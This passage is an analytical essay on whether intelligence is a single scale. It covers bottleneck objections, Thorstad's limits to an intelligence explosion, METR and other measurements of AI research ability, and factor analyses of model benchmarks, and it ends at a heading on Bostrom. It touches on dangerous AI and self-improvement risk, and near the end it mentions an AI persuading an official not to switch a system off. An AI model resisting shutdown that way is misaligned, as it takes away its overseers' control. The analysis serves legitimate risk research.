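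Human brains may be a poor guide to what is possible, since evolution could have got stuck with an ensemble even if a compact design would work better. The essay also appeals to the no free lunch theorem and suggests that the more pattern there is in the world, the better a single method should do. The commenter doubted this and imagined a flat plain with a hundred tall, sharp spikes. Such a world has plenty of patterns to exploit, but no single pattern runs through all of it, so an agent has to find and climb each spike separately.

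If people do have something like a key-cutting machine, "intelligence" could name a real cause, namely how well that machine works. It would show mainly in how quickly someone picks up unfamiliar skills. The best evidence would be that people who learn one new kind of task quickly also learn unrelated ones quickly, and that a single change speeds up all of this learning. The schooling study was not designed to detect this, because it measured what people could do at age 70, not how fast they could learn something new.

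## The bottleneck objection to AI intelligence arguments

The bottleneck objection is that large gains in some abilities add little overall power while another ability or resource lags. For example, a machine could learn some kinds of task far faster than any person and still be unable to do much with what it learned. If the objection is right, a machine's worst score may be a better guide to its power than its superhuman ones.

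A bottleneck can be inside the mind or outside it. An AI system running a small drug company might design excellent molecules but be unable to tell when a supplier is lying, so the company keeps paying for chemicals that never arrive. This is a mental bottleneck, as executive limits in people are in Kovacs and Conway's theory. Even if the system had perfect judgement, the company would still face external bottlenecks: it must grow cells, buy equipment, wait two years to see whether patients stay well, and persuade a regulator to approve the drug. A software update might remove a mental bottleneck overnight, but external ones, such as the time cells take to grow, would remain.

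### Armstrong's lopsided minds

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, illustrated the mental version of the bottleneck with invented numbers. His forum post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014) describes minds with three abilities, social, spatial and scientific, each scored from 0 to 100. It defines a mind's power as the product of the three scores, so a zero in any ability means no power at all. Armstrong chose a product because a comment by the computer engineer Wei Dai implied that a being with hardly any of one ability would lose to a more rounded one.

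Armstrong then supposed that three designs take equal effort to build:

- (10, 10, 10) has a power of 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000
- (20, 20, 5) has a power of 20 × 20 × 5 = 2,000
- (100, 5, 5) has a power of 100 × 5 × 5 = 2,500

The most lopsided design is the most powerful, even though low scores reduce power in this model. Two of its scores are half those of the balanced design, which cuts its power to a quarter, but the third multiplies that by ten. Armstrong concluded that the most effective and dangerous AI might have only the bare minimum of general ability and an overwhelming advantage in one narrow field.

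The lopsided mind wins only because Armstrong assumed that the same effort yields either 110 lopsided points or 30 balanced ones. The three designs total 30, 45 and 110 points. For any fixed total, a product is highest when the points are spread evenly, and 110 points spread evenly would give a power of about 49,000. Armstrong suggested, without evidence, two ways that equal effort could yield such different totals. Improving the spatial skills of a socially gifted mind might upset a delicate balance in it, or self-improvement might be easier in a narrow field.

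He also had to assume that specialists are hard to combine. In his example, joining (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) in one brain gives only (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205, less than either had alone. If their strengths combined perfectly, the result would be (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000 for twice the effort. Developers would then do best to build many specialists and connect them into a generalist. Armstrong said this was how he usually pictured a dangerous AI.

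One commenter on the post gave an example of why connecting specialists might be hard. Someone planning an expedition like Columbus's could ask one expert about winning over the royal court, another about ships and a third about the crew. None of them could say how much time to spend on each, because that depends on all three answers. Another commenter noted that a narrow tool doesn't need general ability if a person is using it. In Armstrong's terms, a person with 10 in every field who could fully use a machine's 100 in one of them would increase their power from 1,000 to 10,000.

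The model leaves out one advantage of breadth, which commenters also raised. A general system can look for the easiest of many lines of attack and try another if that fails, while a narrow system depends on just one. Armstrong still thought truly general systems deserved the most worry.

### How far one ability can replace another

Multiplying the scores is only one way to combine them. Economists have a formula for combining inputs such as labour and machinery that covers a whole range of cases, and it works just as well for three abilities:

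power = ((x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + x₃^ρ) ÷ 3)^(1/ρ)

The x's are the scores, and ρ (rho) sets how easily one ability can substitute for another. At ρ = 1 the formula is the arithmetic mean, so a point in one ability counts as much as a point in any other. As ρ approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which for three scores is the cube root of Armstrong's product. At ρ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as ρ falls without limit, it approaches the lowest score. The formula is called constant elasticity of substitution. The elasticity is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), which is infinite for the arithmetic mean, 1 for the geometric mean, one half for the harmonic mean and zero for the minimum.

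Suppose a mind with 10 in each of three abilities raises one of them to 1,000. The harmonic mean, for example, rises from 10 to 3 ÷ (1/1,000 + 1/10 + 1/10) = 14.9. The table gives the other results and those for Armstrong's three designs.

| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000, 10, 10 | 340 | 46 | 15 | 10 |
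| 20, 20, 5 | 15 | 12.6 | 10 | 5 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 36.7 | 13.6 | 7.3 | 5 |

A hundredfold gain in one ability can multiply power by 34, 4.6 or 1.5, or leave it unchanged, depending on how far abilities can substitute for one another. The force of the bottleneck objection depends on the same thing, so pointing out that a machine has a weakness settles very little.

Whether power has a ceiling also depends on ρ. With the geometric mean, another thousandfold gain in the strong ability would multiply power by ten again, and so would every further thousandfold gain. With the harmonic mean, power can never pass 15 while the other two abilities stay at 10. Every negative ρ gives a ceiling, but it may be very high. At ρ = −0.1 it is about 577, so improving the strong ability alone could make a mind more than fifty times as powerful.

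A modest change in the formula changes Armstrong's ranking. He ranked the most lopsided of his three designs first, but it comes last under the harmonic mean, and it falls behind the balanced design once ρ drops below about −0.36. No one seems to have measured ρ for minds, and it must differ from job to job, because strengths make up for weaknesses more in some jobs than in others. Knowing a lot of history makes up for knowing no sport in a pub quiz, but a surgeon who doesn't know where the arteries are can't make up for it with steady hands.

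### Thorstad on limits to growth

Thorstad uses bottlenecks as one of five reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion. In an example he borrows from economists, an algorithm has many component processes, and if nine-tenths of them can be sped up but the rest can't, the whole can become at most ten times faster. For instance, if ten steps take an hour each and nine become instant, the job goes from ten hours to one. When steps follow one another, their times add up, so the overall speed is the harmonic mean of the speeds of the steps. Here ρ is −1, and the slow steps do limit the overall speed.

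Thorstad thinks self-improving machines would face many bottlenecks. Search methods and neural network designs may already be close to the best possible, since people have worked on them for decades. Better hardware needs mines, factories and power stations, and he finds it implausible that these could all become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Physics also limits hardware, because the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom and packing more of them together makes chips overheat.

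A related reason is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, each inflation-adjusted billion dollars of drug research in the United States led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s it led to less than one. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. He argues that the difficulty comes from the supply of ideas, so a more intelligent researcher will face it too.

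Small declines in the gain from each redesign matter a great deal when they compound. Suppose a machine's first redesign makes it 10% better, and so does every redesign after that. After 73 rounds it is about a thousand times as good. If each gain is instead nine-tenths the size of the one before (10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on), the machine will never be three times as good as it was at the start. Thorstad is arguing against Chalmers, who held that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad grants that this may hold for a while, but denies that anyone has shown it will hold through round after round of improvement.

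His argument works best against its intended target, growth by many orders of magnitude. It is less reassuring about smaller gains. A ceiling of ten would still allow a rival army, company or hacking group to do everything ten times faster, which would be alarming enough.

One of Thorstad's examples also suggests a way around falling productivity. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive, yet the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years because companies hired more researchers and spent more money. Thorstad rightly calls this unsustainable for an industry that has to hire people. An AI company can copy its AI researchers, so it might keep increasing research effort for much longer, though copying them doesn't provide more factories or electricity.

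### Tools, delegation and catching up

People often work around their weaknesses. Someone who can't multiply large numbers uses a calculator, and someone who struggles with law hires a solicitor. An AI system can do the same by running a program, calling another model or paying a person. Its power then depends less on its own weakest ability than on how well it can find help and check the result. It is still limited, because it won't get help with poor judgement it fails to detect, and helpers can refuse.

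The lagging ability may also be improving. If overall power depends only on the lowest score, and that score doubles every year, then overall power doubles every year too. A current weakness is then a reason to expect a delay, and we can estimate how long the delay might be from how quickly the weak ability is improving.

Better scientists may ease external bottlenecks by needing fewer experiments. They can't make an experiment on living patients run a thousand times faster, but they may choose more informative experiments or correctly predict how some will turn out. Researchers can measure how much thinking reduces the need for experiments, and they have begun to do so in AI research.

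### Long tasks with checkable answers

AI research is a good test of the objection. It requires very different abilities, from writing code to deciding which questions matter, and the idea of an intelligence explosion depends on machines being able to do this research.

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its "time horizon" is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long skilled people take, not how long the model works. To measure this, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on two existing collections of tasks and 66 new, shorter tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models.

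METR's original chart showed the time horizon of leading models doubling about every four months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements, adding more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

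Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially, and said that none had done so. The time horizon now looks like such a measure. But its growth doesn't show that intelligence grows in proportion to the resources invested, because spending on computing has also grown very fast.

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. METR treated the time people need for each task as exactly known, even where few people had tried it or nobody had succeeded. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

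A larger worry is that models may perform worse on real work than on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their internal AI use. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Errors in timing people are far too small to explain these gaps. A likelier explanation is that work inside a company, unlike a test, has unwritten goals and no automatic check at the end.

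Developers train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. This is easy when a computer can check the answers automatically, such as by testing whether a program runs or a proof is valid. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. If so, the gap between the leading and lagging abilities may be widening.

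METR's November report also included tasks that rely on judgement. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the newest models reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier METR had put models "clearly below the bar".

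### How well models choose experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests skill at planning research separately from skill at programming. The tested model describes experiments in words and interprets the results, while a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The eight problems cover areas such as selecting training data and improving an existing model, and each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one specialised AI chip.

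At least two of the 24 recruited experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt became the standard. A model's score is the expert's computing time divided by the model's, so a model that needs 10 hours to reach a result that took the expert 20 hours scores 2. The score therefore measures how far good thinking can replace experiments.

Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, scored 2.3. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but all of it is above the human level of 1. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The scores of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled about every 3 months since.

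Another measure in the same study compares only the quality of the models' final results with the experts', ignoring speed. That score has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no such acceleration. Recent models mostly became faster at reaching results of a given quality.

The overall score of 2.3 is a geometric mean across the problems, and Jaffe and Sherburn report that scores on single problems often differ by orders of magnitude. The mean could therefore hide a bottleneck. Suppose a project has two parts that each take an expert 10 hours, and a model scores 23 on one and 0.23 on the other. Its geometric mean is 2.3, but it needs 26 minutes for the first part and over 43 hours for the second, more than twice the expert's total time. The model is still useful if the expert does the second part. Together they finish in under 10.5 hours, almost twice as fast as the expert alone, though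 the expert's part takes nearly all of that time.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested directly whether more thinking can reduce the need for experiments. They made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had written a large amount of text or its current experiment had finished. This made its use of computing time 1.38 times as efficient but raised the total cost by 53%. The confidence interval for the efficiency gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may be no true gain, but scores rose with the amount of thinking across all four settings they tried.

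Models can also avoid experiments by predicting their results. Models had to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts. The best have closed about half the gap in accuracy between repeating the previous score and making the best predictions that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by about October 2030. Prediction is improving much more slowly than the main score.

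The transcripts also showed that the models were weak at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the best human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied when nothing important had changed, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Models also depended on a clear goal. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop wasn't statistically significant, and the experts never tried this harder version, so they might have done worse too.

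### Inventing methods and choosing questions

Getting more out of known methods is only part of research. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 of the final submissions by originality, and none contained a component that wasn't already in the published literature. Nor did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% changed one of the parts. The result therefore doesn't prove that models can't invent, since inventing something may not be worthwhile with forty hours on one chip.

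Someone must first decide which questions are worth pursuing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this judgment in *TASTE* by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. On 92 pairs where experienced researchers had clear preferences, Claude Fable 5 agreed with those preferences 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They estimate that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time.

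In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature as it stood in 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models did well at anticipating broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This comparison doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of a proposal, but it measures similarity to human researchers more than quality, since a good proposal can differ from what people went on to do.

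Together, these studies show that models lag at telling a real effect from noise and at judging which ideas are worth pursuing. It is unclear from Jaffe and Sherburn's results whether they also lag at inventing methods. Models were weak at designing useful evaluations a year ago and are now borderline. They are stronger at coding than at work that needs judgement, and the best model beats human experts at planning experiments towards a clear target.

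Forecasts depend heavily on how fast the weak abilities improve. Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI progress might speed itself up. The share of simulations in which better research judgement alone sets off a runaway acceleration rose from 51% to 88%. This assumes that AI improves at choosing problems as fast as it improves at planning experiments, but they measured only planning.

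### Whether research as a whole has speeded up

We can also ask whether AI has made research faster overall, rather than testing abilities one by one. If bottlenecks already severely limited research, large gains in coding would have produced little extra progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential information from inside the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent progress from accelerating further.

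This is the most direct evidence against Thorstad's expectation, but outsiders can't fully check it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. A doubling is also compatible with a tight bottleneck. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the other half at their old pace, research would go twice as fast but could go no faster. To rule this out, we would need to see the pace keep rising well past double.

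A company might also not notice a bottleneck yet, because its staff supply whatever the models lack. People choose the questions and reject the bad ideas, while models do more and more of the rest. The models' weak abilities would begin to hold back the work only as the human share became the slow part. In a separate evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers but thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research.

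The remaining human share could matter a great deal. Jaffe and Sherburn combined their results with Cunningham and colleagues' economic model of when AI could keep speeding up its own progress without outside help. In the model, this depends on how much research gains from better researchers, which Cunningham and colleagues put between 0.15 and 0.3. If AI directs all the research, progress sustains itself when the figure is above about 0.21, which covers most of that range. If a third of the research budget still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget.

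## Whether AI models have a general factor

A general factor across AI models is compatible with uneven abilities within each model. A model can be much better at coding than at judging research ideas, even if the models that code best also judge best. Researchers have looked for a general factor by applying Spearman's method to AI models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. They look for what all the scores have in common, as in the one-factor model of human scores.

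Five benchmarks are common in this work. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, GSM8K has school arithmetic problems, MATH has competition maths problems, HumanEval has short programming tasks, and GPQA Diamond has doctoral-level science questions. These tasks are different enough that strong correlations between their scores would be worth explaining. But Shalizi found a leading factor even in the attributes of cars, so we learn little from finding one in AI models until we know why the scores correlate.

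### The first studies

In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 language models and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. They settled on three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that the largest factor, comprehension, correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. The three factors also correlated with one another, as Thurstone's abilities do in people. The three-factor model fitted the data poorly, which Burnell and colleagues had expected with so few models.

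David Ilić and Gilles Gignac used a much larger sample in 2024. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and kept 591 after removing those too similar to others. The average correlation between the 12 tests was 0.73, and one general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. They had hoped to sort the tests into abilities that psychologists recognise, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but no such grouping fitted the data acceptably.

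Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that researchers who found a general factor in AI models thought "achievement" described the models better than "intelligence". The factor resembled crystallised intelligence, or accumulated knowledge, and they found little evidence of fluid intelligence. Chollet had similarly argued that developers can produce skill with enough training data.

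### Age, size and other shared causes

If we gave a spelling test to children aged 5 to 15 and measured their feet, the results would correlate strongly, because older children spell better and have bigger feet. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing people of the same age. Studies of AI models usually combine models released over several years. Newer models are better at nearly everything, and larger models tend to be too, so release date and size both cause the same problem.

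David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute lists some other shared causes. Developers train their models on overlapping internet text, so the models may be good at the same things because they learned from the same pages. Developers also work to raise scores on the benchmarks they know people pay attention to. A student who crams for five exams will improve in all five, whether or not the subjects are related. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests.

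A partial correlation estimates how closely two benchmarks would agree among models released at the same time. If the benchmarks have a correlation of r₁₂ with each other, and correlations of r₁d and r₂d with release date, it is

(r₁₂ − r₁d × r₂d) ÷ √((1 − r₁d²)(1 − r₂d²))

Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.80, and each correlates at 0.85 with release date. Date alone would produce a correlation of 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 between them. Controlling for date, their partial correlation is (0.80 − 0.7225) ÷ (1 − 0.7225), or about 0.28. This result depends heavily on the correlations with date; if they were 0.70 instead of 0.85, the partial correlation would be about 0.61.

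Adjusting for date can also remove too much. Newer models are trained with more computing power and better methods, and some of these improvements may raise every ability at once. Such improvements would be the kind of common cause we are looking for, but the adjustment would remove most of their effect because they accumulate steadily over time. The adjusted figures show only whether a model that is ahead of its contemporaries on one benchmark also tends to be ahead on others.

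### What remains after the adjustments

Kearns adjusted for model size, using 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems on which earlier language models had done worse than the average person. Krakauer adjusted for release date, using the 19 models that had scores on all five of the benchmarks described above. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, also adjusted for date, using a leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. Of its 421 entries, 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks, and a few of those repeated a model with a different setting for how much it reasons.

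| Study | What it measured | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Average correlation between tasks | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | Leading component's share of all variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | First factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common | 74.5% | 59.6% |

The general factor shrank in all three studies but did not disappear. In Krakauer's data, release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark, which means correlations of 0.69 to 0.85. Yet after the adjustment, the benchmarks still correlated at 0.71 on average. They had correlated more strongly to begin with than the pair in the example. (Krakauer gives the starting average as 0.82, but that figure comes from a different set of eight benchmarks. A leading component of 90% implies about 0.88 for these five.)

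Zhu's result is much less certain. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33.

Kearns argues that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size. In his ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. In his preferred statistical model, which includes size, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. But that model also rescales the scores to allow for progress that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. When Kearns rescaled the scores without including size, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%. The rescaling therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and including size made almost no difference.

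The same correlations can often be described either with or without a general factor, so the correlations themselves are a better guide than either description. If 19 tasks have an average correlation of 0.48, the leading component must account for at least half of the variance. Size explains part of the general factor in these models but leaves much of it unexplained.

### Whether the factor is getting weaker

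Krakauer's main claim is that the general factor became stronger and then weaker. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the scores are missing, because developers stop using old benchmarks and early models were never tested on the new ones. He grouped the models into four periods and calculated, for each period, the leading component's share of the variance on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval.

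| Period | Models with all four scores | Leading component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers at first took the same approach, training ever larger networks on more data, so their models improved at everything together. Then they began to specialise. OpenAI introduced o1 in late 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 followed in 2025. These reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, which Krakauer suggests helps more with difficult mathematics and science than with recalling facts.

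The fall to 64%, the paper's most striking number, comes from only four models, which Krakauer says is too few for a significance test. Even if four benchmarks were unrelated, the leading component among four models would account for about 60% of the variance on average, because a few scores would line up by chance.

Krakauer has somewhat better evidence from the two middle periods, each of which included seven models. With GPQA Diamond added, the leading component's share fell from 92% to 77%. He thinks this must reflect a real divergence between models, since there is almost no time trend within a six-month period. But the earlier period lasted over a year, so the general improvement of models over time could have raised its figure more. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. When most models approach full marks, they have less room to differ, which can itself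 weaken correlations. Shalizi's simulated test-takers showed a similar effect when he kept only the high scorers.

More recent data show no collapse, although they come from other benchmarks and so aren't directly comparable. In Zhu's data from July 2026, all the correlations were positive, with an average of 0.79, and the leading component accounted for 79% of the variance.

Krakauer also argues that specialised abilities trade off against one another after accounting for the general factor. When he removed the leading component from the five-benchmark scores, seven of the ten correlations became negative, and the average was −0.24. But nearly any set of scores would give a similar result. His leading component is almost a plain average of the five scores, so removing it leaves how far each model scores above or below its own average on each benchmark. Each model's five differences add up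 to roughly zero, so a model above its average on some benchmarks must be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this alone makes the correlations average about −0.25.

MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59, so models that do better than expected on competition mathematics tend to do better than expected on doctoral-level science too. GSM8K and HumanEval also still correlated, at 0.53.

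### How many factors there are

The number of factors a study finds depends partly on its rule for which factors to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps any factor that accounts for more variance than a single benchmark does. Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if it is larger than the corresponding factor in random data, and it often keeps fewer. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 60 models on 44 benchmarks and found several factors that resemble distinct skills. According to Zhu, it used Kaiser's rule and found eight factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used parallel analysis on 156 models and 10 benchmarks and kept a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance.

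The result also depends on the choice of benchmarks. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that factor analysis can reveal the structure of ability only if the tests cover nearly every relevant aspect of it, and that psychologists needed decades to achieve such coverage for people. It cites Burnell's finding of three factors and Ilić's of one as a sign that AI researchers have not yet achieved it. A narrow set of tests can also have a strong common factor of its own. *AGC-Bench* (2026), a creativity benchmark, reports one that accounts for 81.5% of the variance among 83 models across six creative domains.

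Epoch AI compared benchmarks in four categories: mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics benchmark is therefore nearly as good a guide to its rank on a coding benchmark as to its rank on another mathematics benchmark. However, the range of the models' release dates inflates both correlations.

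To test whether extra factors improve prediction, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. On the four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools, a simple average of a model's other scores accounted for 77% of the variance, and three factors accounted for 81%. This gain was statistically reliable with the methods that predicted best, but the simple average did better with a different family of methods. A single number therefore captures most of the differences between these models, though extra factors may capture slightly more.

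In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the leading component accounts for only about half of the variance, perhaps because the benchmarks are more varied and include video and control of a computer. The second component is barely larger than chance would produce. Models that score high on it are good at long tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and GPT-5 is at the other end. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and computer tasks, so this second dimension probably reflects a company's priorities more than the structure of intelligence.

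### Tests made for people

Haznitrama and colleagues wanted to know whether standard benchmarks miss basic abilities that psychologists test in people. They adapted three tests for ten AI models. The first is Raven's matrices. In the second, the model looks for tokens hidden in boxes and has to avoid reopening boxes that can't contain one. In the third, it works out an unstated rule for sorting cards and has to notice when the rule changes.

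A model's average on these tests correlated at 0.86 with its average on 11 standard benchmarks, so the general factor seems to extend to them. But scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09, which is surprising given the test's reputation as a measure of *g* in people. That estimate comes from ten models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Scores on the picture puzzles correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles, but only six models had taken both.

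People and models also found different things difficult. In an earlier study, people solved 81% of the picture puzzles, but Haznitrama's volunteers solved only about 44% of a version made of letters, digits and symbols. Most models did better with the symbols. In the token search, people mainly struggled to remember which boxes they had opened, and they scored almost perfectly when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had that record, yet several scored near zero on the hard picture version. We therefore can't assume that a single score that ranks models also measures people on the same scale.

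An ability profile avoids some of these problems. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The definition relies on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a modern version of Carroll's hierarchy of human abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues test ten kinds of ability separately and combine the results into an AGI score from 0% to 100%. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) matches these ten to the human abilities in the theory, such as reasoning to fluid intelligence and knowledge to crystallised intelligence.

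Hendrycks and colleagues found that AI systems were narrower than well-educated people overall but far better at some tasks. According to the summary in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the systems were strong where knowledge mattered most but had critical weaknesses elsewhere, especially in storing long-term memories. They therefore didn't meet the definition, which requires matching people across the whole range of abilities.

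The total can hide such a weakness. Suppose the ten abilities count equally, and a model gets full marks for nine and zero for storing memories. Its AGI score would be 90%, but anyone using it as an assistant would have to explain the job again every day.

A factor analysis could miss the same weakness completely. If every model scored zero on a memory test, the test would contribute nothing to the general factor, just as retelling a short story contributes nothing to *g* when every adult gets full marks.

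### What the factor shows about one model

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses the models' results to estimate how difficult each benchmark is. The index has no natural unit, so Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For each benchmark, a curve shows the score to expect from a model with a given index value.

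Epoch AI's index has no true zero, so GPT-5's 15% higher score doesn't mean it is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI designed the scale so that equal differences in score should in theory be equally impressive. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of these differences depends on modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ points. The essay also points out that the index measures a tendency to get high benchmark scores, which is related to capability but not identical to it.

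Even so, a model with a high score on the index will probably do well on a new benchmark that resembles the existing ones. This prediction is weaker for a model trained for one field. Epoch AI warns that such a model can have a low score despite being very capable in its own field, and that developers can raise a model's score by training it for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

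In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models and warned that leaderboard averages contain a lot of measurement noise. A model ranked two places above another may therefore not be better.

The general factor does not show that one ability explains all of a model's successes. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers have to work on each one. They do so because customers want models that can do many things, so the scores still rise together.

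In the contingent world, each AI company has separate teams for mathematics, coding and law that share nothing. A company with ten times as much money as another would do better at all three. Across many companies with different budgets, the three skills would therefore correlate, and a factor analysis would find a strong general factor, though it would mainly measure budgets. This applies Shalizi's argument about good childhoods to machines.

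Epoch AI sees the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding and computer tasks did not make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. The large sums developers spend on specialised training data are stronger evidence, since a developer who could improve everything at once would have less need for such data. But training on specialised data might also improve other abilities, so this evidence isn't conclusive. Epoch AI proposes finding an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained for and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. The picture version of Raven's matrices is a rough version of this test, but ten models are too few to settle the question.

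Changing a single model would be a more direct test. A developer could train it only on mathematics and then test it on law, coding and visual puzzles. If its scores improved on all of them, the model would have something like the common cause that Spearman had in mind.

For many practical purposes, we don't need to know whether AI models have a general factor. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that researchers should measure generality directly, as a model's expected performance over a broad range of tasks, without assuming that a hidden property called intelligence produces it. The paper also argues for recording how success changes with difficulty, because models with the same average can fail at different tasks. If two models both succeed at 80% of tasks, but one fails only at the hardest and the other fails at some trivial ones, the first is easier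 to rely on.

Their proposal separates breadth from any claim about its cause, but someone still has to choose the tasks and decide how often each kind appears. Legg and Hutter faced the same difficulty when they chose weights for environments. A strong general factor makes this choice matter less, because most reasonable selections of tasks will rank the models in a similar order. This applies much less to tasks that current benchmarks leave out.

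## Which AI risk arguments need a single scale of intelligence

Benchmarks leave out many of the tasks that matter most in arguments about AI risk, such as persuading an official not to switch a system off. This is a serious problem for the arguments that depend on an overall score for machines and people, but others assume much less.

### Davis and Bensinger on Bostrom's scale

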